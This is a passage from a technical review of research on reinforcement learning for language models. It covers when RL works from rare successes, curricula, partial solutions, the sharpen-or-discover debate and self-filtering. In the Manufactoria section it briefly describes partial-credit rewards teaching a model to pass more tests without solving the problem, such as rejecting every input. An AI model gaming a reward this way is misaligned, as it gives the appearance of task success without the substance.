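An ordinary language model can be ready for RL early in pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to *checkpoints*, versions of the model saved along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint onwards, RL alone did about as well as the usual sequence of fine-tuning on written solutions followed by RL.

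A 2% success rate is far above the rates at which RL stalls. Each group in these runs had 32 attempts, so if every problem had a 2% success rate, 48% of the groups would contain at least one success. The true figure was probably lower, because some problems are much harder than others and the 2% was measured using prompts with eight worked examples, which the RL-trained models weren't given.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs succeeded and others failed when only the random seed differed. The 18% comes from a successful run. In a failed run that the paper describes in detail, the model learned to format its answers correctly but not to solve the problems, so its reward on validation problems stopped at 10%, the partial credit for correct formatting. The training reward didn't reveal the failure, because its curve was almost identical in the successful run. Like the key-and-hammer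 runs near their boundary, these results are consistent with a threshold that affects the probability of success rather than cleanly separating checkpoints that succeed from those that fail.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by RL at every stage of pre-training. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. Training a model four times as large on the same data raised its scores before and after RL, but RL didn't improve them by any more than it had for the smaller model. Keeping the model small and adding about 10 billion tokens of mathematics to its pre-training made the gain from RL much larger. More than a billion of those tokens were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so the experiment is better evidence for pre-training on text close to the target task than for pre-training on mathematics in general. The original data were already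 about 20% mathematics, so a model trained on ordinary web text might have needed far more than 4 billion tokens to reach the same point.

Training runs with groups of 5 or 64 attempts per problem ended at similar accuracy, so more attempts did not make up for a weak starting model. The smaller groups used less computing power, especially on hard problems. This agrees with the finding from the puzzles that a second success in the same group adds little.

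### Knowing the parts without being able to combine them

A model may be able to perform every step of a solution and still never produce the full solution. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 51234 into 12345, and G then turns that into 42345. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G, and an attempt earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

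Qu prepared each of three small models in several ways. Some versions learned only F, and some learned both operations separately. Some then also saw 100 or 300 worked combinations. Every version went through the same 150 RL updates, repeated with three random seeds. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL.

| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
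| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.5% → 39.9% | 0.1% → 23.4% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The versions that had learned both operations could perform each one almost perfectly on its own, but none of them solved any test problem in 64 attempts per problem. Both Qwen models still solved none after RL. A hundred worked examples combining the two operations raised the Qwen models' success rate to about 5%, and RL then multiplied that rate by about seven. RL therefore improved the Qwen models only once they could occasionally solve a whole problem, even though they already had the component skills.

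Gemma looks like an exception, since it also started from zero and still reached 47.6%. But Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It therefore had a few successes to learn from, which the test had not detected. If test problems were as hard as training problems, a model that solves 6 in 2,000 would solve none of 150 about 64% of the time. A check for rare successes should therefore use the problems on which RL will train.

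In the rows without separate practice on G, models trained on 300 combinations used G correctly within some complete solutions, but got it right at most 1% of the time when Qu asked for G by itself. A test of isolated skills can miss a skill that the model has only in context. Practice on the parts still reduced the number of worked examples needed to teach the combination, since 100 were enough for models that knew both operations but not for models that knew only F. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not establish whether measuring the parts improves predictions when we already know how often the model produces whole solutions.

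An earlier, well-known result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They gave 25 string-transforming functions invented names such as "func_16" and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then trained the model with RL on problems that showed only the names, and tested it on combinations of functions it had not seen during RL.

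When RL used only single functions, accuracy on single functions rose to about 90%, but it stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on anything longer. When RL included nested pairs, accuracy on chains of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had not practised on either length. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same pairs barely improved accuracy on longer chains.

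Before RL, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, and over a third misread its structure. After RL on pairs of functions, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common remaining mistake was an error inside a single function. The new skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Among models that had learned the basics of Countdown, RL on string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model without those basics failed completely, even if it had become good at nesting functions.

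The two experiments are compatible because they began from different success rates. The model that Yuan and colleagues used already solved some nested pairs before RL, so training produced rewards from the start. Qu's Qwen models had the component skills but no measurable success on any combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one study. RL on chains of three to five arithmetic problems worked when earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but had no effect when the fine-tuning had included only single problems. *Select and Improve* calls this finding "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result. The choice of training problems may explain much of the disagreement, since Yuan and colleagues started RL on the shortest combinations and *Select and Improve* started on longer ones.

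In more varied mathematics, too, practicing skills separately is a poor substitute for practicing them together. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but models still mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. Transfer works better in the other direction. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, although combined tasks are harder to supervise.

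Once a model has practised chaining steps, rare successes can be enough. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pre-trained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements and then rewarded only correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the base model had rarely solved even with far more attempts. (Whether such gains are new abilities or sharper versions of old ones is the subject of the next section.)

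### Habits that make search possible

Two models can start with the same low score and respond very differently to RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical RL training on Countdown puzzles to two base models of similar size and low initial accuracy, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. By the end of training, at 250 steps, it solved about 60% of the puzzles, compared with 30% for Llama.

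The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that is failing), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before RL began, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama hardly showed these habits at any point in training. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B generally showed them more often than the small Llama did, but still rarely backtracked.

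A correlation between two models could have many causes, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits directly. They had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and briefly fine-tuned Llama on them before RL. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when the fine-tuning examples included backtracking. Fine-tuning on blank reasoning of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Blank reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped trying the habits during RL.

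Llama improved just as much when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, so the examples can't have helped by giving away correct solutions. Their content may still have mattered, because a wrong Countdown solution can contain correct arithmetic, sensible checks and a well-timed change of plan.

Llama could also learn the habits from text unrelated to Countdown. The researchers selected mathematical web pages that contained the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pre-training on the result. The set had only 8.3 million tokens, yet Llama then improved about as much as Qwen did. A control set made the same way from pages with few signs of the habits had little effect. Because the two sets had the same size, format and rewriter, this is the best evidence in the study that the habits themselves matter.

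To judge whether RL can teach a strategy, one has to count the successes that use it. Initial success rates would not have revealed the difference between these models. Llama succeeded often enough for RL to teach it something, as its 30% shows, but it rarely found solutions by searching, checking and trying again. Similarly, in the key and hammer case, a model wins most of its games and still fails to learn the switch.

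The study covers one game and two small models, and the useful habits probably depend on the task. Even within Countdown, when Llama was first trained on examples of all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. Writing a poem or operating a website may call for different habits.

### The edge of competence

If a model needs some successes but gains little from problems it has mastered, the best training problems should lie just beyond what it can do reliably. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this using 100-million-parameter models and artificial word problems. A program generated a network of interdependent quantities and turned it into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. A solution counted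 as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

Researchers pre-trained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, it could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range they call its *edge of competence*, but almost never those with 15 to 20. RL on problems from the edge raised the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) both there and on the harder range, by up to 42 percentage points. RL on familiar problems made the model solve them more reliably but did not raise its pass@128 on them. When the training problems were far too hard, the gains disappeared.

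Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves when given more attempts. As the model improves, harder problems move into this range, so trainers have to recheck periodically which problems qualify.

A second experiment measured how much pre-training data a model needs from a new setting before RL can extend its skill there. The model saw problems of every length in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL could not transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, or about 100 million tokens, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model needed only the simplest examples from the new setting, as long as it had practised long chains of reasoning in another. The experiment does not show where the threshold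 lies between 0.1% and 1%.

Developers can also prepare a model by *mid-training*, a stage between pre-training and RL that continues next-token prediction on data closer to the target task. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL, using problems at the edge of the model's ability for both. Mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the most reliable performance on problems at that edge, while a little mid-training with a lot of RL worked best on the hardest problems. On those hardest problems, a combination of the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. In this setting, then, a developer gets better results by using some of the compute for mid-training, which makes successes more common before RL begins, than by using it all for RL.

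### A wall or a price

These failures could mean that RL cannot teach some abilities until the base model improves, or only that the researchers used too few attempts. The key-and-hammer experiments are the clearest test because they varied both the starting competence and the number of attempts, and there the obstacle was too few attempts. According to the formula, a switch rate of 1 in 232 requires about four times the standard number of attempts for even odds. A rate ten times lower requires about 40 times the standard number, or some 4 million attempts. The number needed rises in proportion to the rarity of the switch, as the theory in the previous section predicts.

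Failed runs in that world also did little lasting damage. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued 30 runs that had not taken off, 21 took off, compared with 9 of 10 new runs given the same extra training, a difference that could be due to chance. Continuing a run worked better than restarting from the base model. With one long run, 9 of 10 seeds took off, but when the researchers split the same budget into eight short runs, only 3 of 10 seeds had a run that took off.

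The other experiments don't show whether RL could never have worked or only needed to run longer, because they did not test much longer RL on the models that failed. Qu's Qwen models had no successes in 9,600 test attempts, which is compatible with an average success rate as high as about 1 in 3,000. Gemma still learned, even though its success rate on the training problems may have been about 1 in 20,000. Zhang and colleagues also used the same amount of RL at every level of pre-training exposure, so their result at 0.1% shows only that RL failed with that amount.

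Llama's plateau on Countdown is a better candidate for a barrier that more training can't overcome. The model was already earning rewards with its usual style of reasoning, and more of the same training might have strengthened that style instead of leading to backtracking. But the runs stopped after 250 steps, and the key was also a highly rewarded alternative that longer training usually overcame.

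A model's success rate can be above zero and still be far too low for RL to be practical. Suppose that a model succeeds once in a billion attempts, and that RL needs about 35 successful groups, as it did in the puzzles. The model would have to make about 35 billion attempts before its success rate had an even chance of taking off. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, that is 35 trillion tokens, 700 times as many as Bansal and colleagues used to pre-train their model. Long tasks can easily have success rates this low.

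Changing the base model often takes far fewer resources than running more RL. A hundred worked combinations improved Qu's Qwen models more than the entire RL run had without them, and 8.3 million tokens of suitable text changed how Llama responded to RL. Both depended on someone or something that already had the missing skill. A program can write correct combinations of F and G, and Claude could demonstrate backtracking to a smaller model. Without such a source, developers have to run more attempts, find a way to reward partial progress, or find easier problems that exercise the same skill.

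## Whether training can reach what the base model never produces

RL can strengthen solutions that a model finds only once in thousands of attempts, but researchers disagree about whether it can also produce solutions that the base model would practically never have written. Some think RL only *sharpens*, making a model more reliable at giving solutions it could already produce, while others think it can also *discover* such new solutions. The answer affects how predictable thresholds are. If RL only sharpened, a developer could find out everything that RL might teach a model by drawing enough samples from it beforehand.

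### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after training and argued that training sharpens abilities the base model already has. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, while pass@k with a large k shows roughly how many it can solve at all when given many attempts. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Each trained model and its base model received the same prompts, without worked examples.

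The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During training, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

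Yue and colleagues then measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, often let a model solve problems it could not solve before.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per problem and counted the problems that each model solved at least once. Their main subject was ProRL, an unusually long RL run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which includes measures to keep the model trying varied solutions. ProRL is also a standard exhibit for the other side. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite it as evidence that long training can extend a model's abilities on puzzles where the base model does poorly. The two projects share four authors. For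 the second version of ProRL, the counts were:

| | Trained model solves it | Trained model never solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model never solves it | 48 | 793 |

After training, the model failed on 7% of the problems the base model could solve and solved 6% of those it could not. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the model lost 3.6 problems for each one it gained, but the base model could solve about three times as many problems as it could not, so there were far more to lose. Of the 48 problems gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and some were logic puzzles such as graph colouring, which fits the claim made for ProRL.

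Chance also moves problems between the cells of this table. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average may not solve it in a given sample of 5,000. But chance alone should move about as many problems in each direction, so it does not explain why the losses outnumber the gains.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

A correct final answer can be a guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such guesses inflate the base models' scores at large k. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the written reasoning is correct too. ("CoT" stands for chain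 of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL on 17,000 mathematics problems, and had another language model check each solution's reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, they saw the same crossover as Yue and colleagues. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

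Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading some solutions by hand. Among the grade-school problems they examined, the base model rarely solved 25, but it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found sound solutions to five of the six rarely solved 2024 AIME problems that they could judge. Guessing therefore explains some of the base models' success but not all of it. How much it explains on hard competitions is uncertain, because each AIME has only 30 problems and Wen and colleagues mainly used an 8-billion-parameter model as their judge.

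Guessing matters much less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, but the results there conflict. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones there too, whereas Wen and colleagues found that the trained model AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a clear lead on most versions of a programming benchmark, even with 1,024 attempts. The two groups tested models with different training recipes, so some recipes may widen the set of problems a model can solve while others narrow it.

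Pass@1 can also rise because a model finishes more answers within the token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied 20 released models that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning before RL. Their developers and testers limit the number of tokens per answer, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: *finishing* more answers within the limit, *reliability* on finished answers, and *reach*. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts.

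With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. For the second version of ProRL, it accounted for the entire gain on physics at the limit used in training. Giving the base models more tokens often had the same effect as RL. On the problems where RL helped the models finish within 4,000 tokens and score higher, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Where the base models already had enough tokens, most of the gain from RL was in reliability.

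Reach never contributed more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Its true contribution was probably even smaller, because a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, so many of the problems counted towards reach were probably within the base model's ability. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of these cases held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

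The sharpening view is therefore mostly right about released models, but it is weaker as a claim about what RL can do. RL usually trains a model on a large mixture of problems, and the ones the model never solves contribute nothing to its training. An experiment that tests for discovery has to concentrate on those problems and give the model some way to start.

### A family of puzzles learned from zero

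Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Its hardest test of learning is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. One kind of component removes the first symbol and directs the robot according to that symbol's colour, and another adds a symbol to the end of the tape. The researchers invented a written programming language for these factories and made new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pre-training.

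The experiments concentrated on a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

The researchers tried three reward schemes. When a program earned a reward only for passing every test, RL made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, that share rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The third scheme started with this partial credit and then switched to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly all of the test puzzles.

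Partial credit probably failed on its own because a program can pass many tests without containing the right idea. For example, a factory that rejects every robot is right about every tape that lacks the sequence. Nearly every group of attempts lacked a complete solution, and in those groups partial credit reinforced whichever program passed the most tests. Most updates therefore taught the model to pass more tests without solving the problem. Under the strict reward, groups without a complete solution don't change the model, so the few complete programs determine what it learns.

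The strict reward could do this only after the warm-up had made it possible to find complete programs. Each training step included 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, a complete program turns up about once every 13 steps, and at 0.1% in most steps. The two-action equation also predicts a long plateau followed by a steep rise when the starting rate is low, so the shape of the curve does not by itself show that the model had a sudden insight.

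The 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate as high as about 1 in 4,300, so a defender of the sharpening view could argue that the base model might still have solved a puzzle with enough attempts. But the test Yue and colleagues proposed, sampling the base model a realistic number of times, would have put these puzzles outside its ability, and training brought them within it. Sampling before training therefore can't reveal everything RL can teach.

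The warm-up does not always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete program. The skills a model learns this way can also be narrow. After Sun and colleagues trained the same base model to write simulations of bouncing balls, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, but almost none that needed a new kind of solution, such as setting up a perfectly repeating path.

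The researchers also tried to shorten the plateau. Adding up to three recent successes to later groups made the HAS run take off sooner, but its success rate then rose more slowly. Showing the model which tests its program had failed, and letting it continue, also led to an earlier take-off but made training less stable, and the model sometimes repeated its wrong program despite the feedback.

### Which easier problems help

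Partial credit is useful only where a verifier can grade incomplete work. Training on easier problems first is an alternative, and Sun and colleagues showed that the kind of problem matters as well as its difficulty. They trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally hard. In one, the factory had to recognise repeating patterns of colours. In the other, it had to read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a given value. The model then mastered HAS almost completely after the pattern puzzles but made little progress after the number puzzles, presumably because finding a sequence in a tape is much more like matching a pattern than comparing numbers.

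The star-graph experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh show in more detail how an easy problem can fail to help. They also show why methods designed for scarce rewards could not teach the hard graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes.

Two of these methods, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, are designed to give feedback on each reasoning step. They estimate the chance of success before and after a step by having a model complete the solution several times from each point, then use the difference to score the step. If every completion fails, both estimates are zero and the step gets no credit or blame. Methods like these can extract more information from successes, but they need some successes to start with.

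Prakash and Buvanesh then let models that could solve the hard graphs write the completions for Progress Rewards. About half of the steps now received a non-zero score, but the model in training still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one in training, which may be unable to solve a graph from a step that a stronger model can recover from.

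Mixing in graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem, but two other kinds of easy graph did not. With either of them, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Its written reasoning shows that when the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, it often explored two branches and then answered, which is a poor strategy when there are ten. When the easy graphs had five branches of two nodes, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to return from a dead end.

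Both kinds of easy graph allowed a shortcut that is useless on the hard ones. The medium-sized graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did not, because solving them reliably requires following a branch to its end, going back and trying another. A model trained only on the medium-sized graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. Including hard graphs in the training raised this to about 85%. Most of the new ability therefore came from practice on problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

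It would be hard to tell in advance which easy problems contain such shortcuts, but the model did not need a careful selection. It learned to solve all four kinds of graph when Prakash and Buvanesh trained it on an equal mix of them. They recommend including problems of every available difficulty, although they tested this on only one task with one small model.

### How large the steps between problems can be

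Huang and colleagues, whose proof about long chains of steps appeared earlier, also analysed training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. They call the progress from easy to hard an *implicit curriculum*, because the trainer never schedules it. In their theory, the speed of this progress depends on $R$, the ratio between each problem length and the next shorter one. With lengths of 5, 15 and 45 steps, for example, $R$ is 3.

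At each step, the network has to pick the right instruction from all those in the prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that it gives to the correct next result, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. The training signal from problems with $L$ steps is then roughly proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first factor shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so long problems are useless at the start of training. The second factor makes a problem useless once the network has mastered it, because nothing is left to correct.

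The value of $\Delta$ is lower for long problems because they contain more instructions to choose from. Suppose the network gives the right instruction 20 times as much weight as each of the others. The right instruction then gets 83% of the network's attention among 5 instructions, 59% among 15 and 37% among 35. As training on short problems raises this weight, 15-step problems start to provide a training signal while 5-step problems still do, so progress continues smoothly from one length to the next. Problems of 35 steps need a much larger weight, and by the time the network approaches it, the network solves the short problems almost perfectly and learns little more from them.

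With large ratios, the result is a long plateau on the harder problems, followed by a rapid rise. The network continues to improve during the plateau, because the short problems still sharpen its choices slightly, but the success rate on the long problems does not show this. Let $C$ be the longest chain that the network can learn without help from shorter ones, and $d$ the number of possible states. Huang and colleagues proved that a small ratio shortens the total training time by a factor of at least about

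$$d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$$

This holds for very large $d$ and leaves out logarithmic terms. The advantage shrinks as the ratio grows. In the theory, large gaps only delay learning, but the delay can exceed any realistic budget.

Their experiments agree with this picture. A small network that trained on chains of 5, 15 and 45 steps progressed from each length to the next. With chains of 5 and 35 steps, it learned the short ones, but its success on the long ones stayed near zero for the whole run.

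The researchers then trained ordinary language models to multiply two numbers of equal length. When trained on one length at a time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy on three-digit and four-digit numbers within 100 steps, but had no success with five-digit numbers in 1,000 steps. When the researchers mixed every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the next shorter one had improved. In mixtures with larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

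Going from three-digit to six-digit numbers doubles the number of digits but quadruples the number of single-digit products in long multiplication, so the gap is larger than the digit count suggests. Outside artificial tasks, nobody has an agreed way to measure the distance between two problems. The theory also varies only the length of a problem, whereas the graph and Manufactoria experiments show that problems must also resemble each other in the right way. A model may learn nothing useful from a short problem that has a shortcut, even if the problem is close to the target in length.

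### Starting partway through a solution

Some hard problems have no suitable easier versions but may have a known solution. *POPE* (2026) makes such a problem easier by giving the model a short opening section of the solution and an instruction to build on it. The model then completes the solution, and RL rewards the attempts that succeed.

A partial solution can help so much on long tasks because it leaves fewer steps for the model to get right. In the earlier example of 20 steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, a model that receives the first 15 steps succeeds about once in 32 attempts instead of once in a million. Groups of attempts that would all have failed now contain some successes.

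The developers could instead fine-tune the model on the known solutions, but *POPE* describes partial solutions as poor training targets. In its method, the model starts from the opening section of a solution, a point it would rarely have reached alone, and learns only from the text it then writes itself. The paper reports that the skills carry over to the same problems without the opening section. On a set of hard training problems, the method solved 10% more than standard RL within 16 attempts. It also raised scores on two new competition benchmarks, and the gains persisted when the training data included easy problems. Huang and colleagues mention PrefixRL as another method that makes problems effectively easier by starting attempts from part of a solution.

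Other results suggest that help of this kind does not always transfer. Yang took problems that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved and gave the model their physical set-up in five different ways. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it worked better than plain RL on new problems. Two released models whose developers had used hints in training, QuestA and KnowRL, gained at most 1.8 percentage points in reach. Yang's experiment was small, and its hints concerned knowledge of physics rather than the opening of a solution. Still, solving a problem with help is a different skill from solving it without help, so a training recipe has to be tested on problems given without help.

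### Learning from failure alone

When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, although the failures rule out some answers. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the prompt, including its own, from methods that change the training target or the loss (the quantity that training minimises). The new target is usually a stronger model's solution. Changing the loss needs no outside help, so it would be the most useful option for abilities that nobody can yet demonstrate.

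Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, developed a method of this type called RL-ZVP. It rewards every attempt in a group where all succeed and penalises every attempt in a group where all fail. For a failed attempt, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t=-\alpha\,(H_{\max}-H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that point, which measures how evenly the model spread probability across its options. $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is smallest where entropy is highest, which is meant to preserve the points where the model could take another path.

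With the same number of attempts, RL-ZVP's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 2.8 percentage points higher than GRPO's for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 5.2 points higher for one with 8 billion. Le and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using the smaller model and three of the benchmarks. The full method averaged 49.9%, compared with 47.8% without penalties for groups in which every attempt failed and 46.8% for GRPO. A version with equal penalties and rewards for all tokens did no better than GRPO, so the improvement depended on the weighting by entropy.

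These models could solve some problems from the start, though the larger one at first had mixed results on only about 2% of the problems in each batch. The experiments therefore show that failures can add useful information to successes, but not whether failures are enough by themselves. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) comes closer to testing this by training only on groups of attempts with identical rewards, where its method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. But these groups also include ones in which every attempt succeeds.

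Penalizing wrong answers probably isn't enough on its own to find a very rare solution. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, and training eliminates wrong answers that together held half of the probability. If the freed probability spreads over the remaining answers in proportion to their existing probabilities, the correct one rises only to two in a million. It could rise further if the wrong answers shared a mistake that the model learned to avoid. But wrong answers also share many correct steps with right ones, and penalties could discourage those steps too.

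Heavy penalties for failure can also damage the model. One method that Prakash and Buvanesh tested gives failures a very large weight when success is rare. On graphs with five branches of five nodes, which plain Dr. GRPO could learn, this method drove the model to repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model prevented the repetition, but the model still learned nothing.

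### How much of a threshold belongs to the model

The same Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was below the threshold for HAS puzzles under one training recipe and above it under another. The choice of model also matters. The model with 1.5 billion parameters failed to learn multiplication when trained only on five-digit numbers, but Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply five-digit and even six-digit numbers with the same kind of training. Better pre-training can also lift a model above the threshold, as the experiments on unfinished models showed.

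The base model determines which partial or related successes are available, and the recipe determines whether training can use them. Partial credit helps only if the model's programs pass different numbers of tests. A mixture of difficulties helps only if the model can already solve some of the problems sometimes, and a partial solution helps only if the model can occasionally finish it. A model that meets none of these conditions is below the threshold for every recipe discussed here except demonstrations. If the model fails only at the target task, it may be close to the threshold despite its score of zero.

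One successful run proves that the model was above the threshold for that recipe, but a failed run leaves open whether another recipe would have worked. This was true of HAS before someone tried a warm-up, and it is still true of the PREPEND puzzles. Researchers can lower their estimate of what a model needs whenever a new recipe succeeds, but they have no general way to show that every recipe would fail.

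What developers know about the task limits which training recipes they can use. They have to write tests that can grade incomplete programs, recognise which easier problems exercise the right skill, or know how a solution begins. They usually have such knowledge for competition mathematics and programming. For an unsolved research problem they may have little of it, and the model's unaided success rate then matters much more, unless the system can write useful intermediate problems for itself.

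## Self-critique: when a model's own judgement is good enough to learn from

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, so developers have tried using the model's own judgement instead. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A model that rarely solves a sudoku may still notice two 3s in the same row. But training on bad judgements makes a model worse, and more training on them does more damage.

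### When filtering raises accuracy

In the simplest method, a model writes many answers, discards those it judges to be wrong, and trains on the rest. Suppose that a share $p$ of its answers to a problem is correct, and that it accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The accepted answers then consist of $pt$ correct ones and $(1-p)f$ wrong ones, so the share of correct answers after filtering is

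$$p'=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The judgement threshold for filtering is $t > f$, where $t$ is the fraction of correct answers the model accepts and $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. Only above this threshold does filtering raise the share of correct answers above its starting value, $p$. Suppose that 20% of the answers are correct. If a model accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, 33% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 40% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 14%. Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by $t/f$, so in the first case the ratio goes from 1:4 to 1:2.

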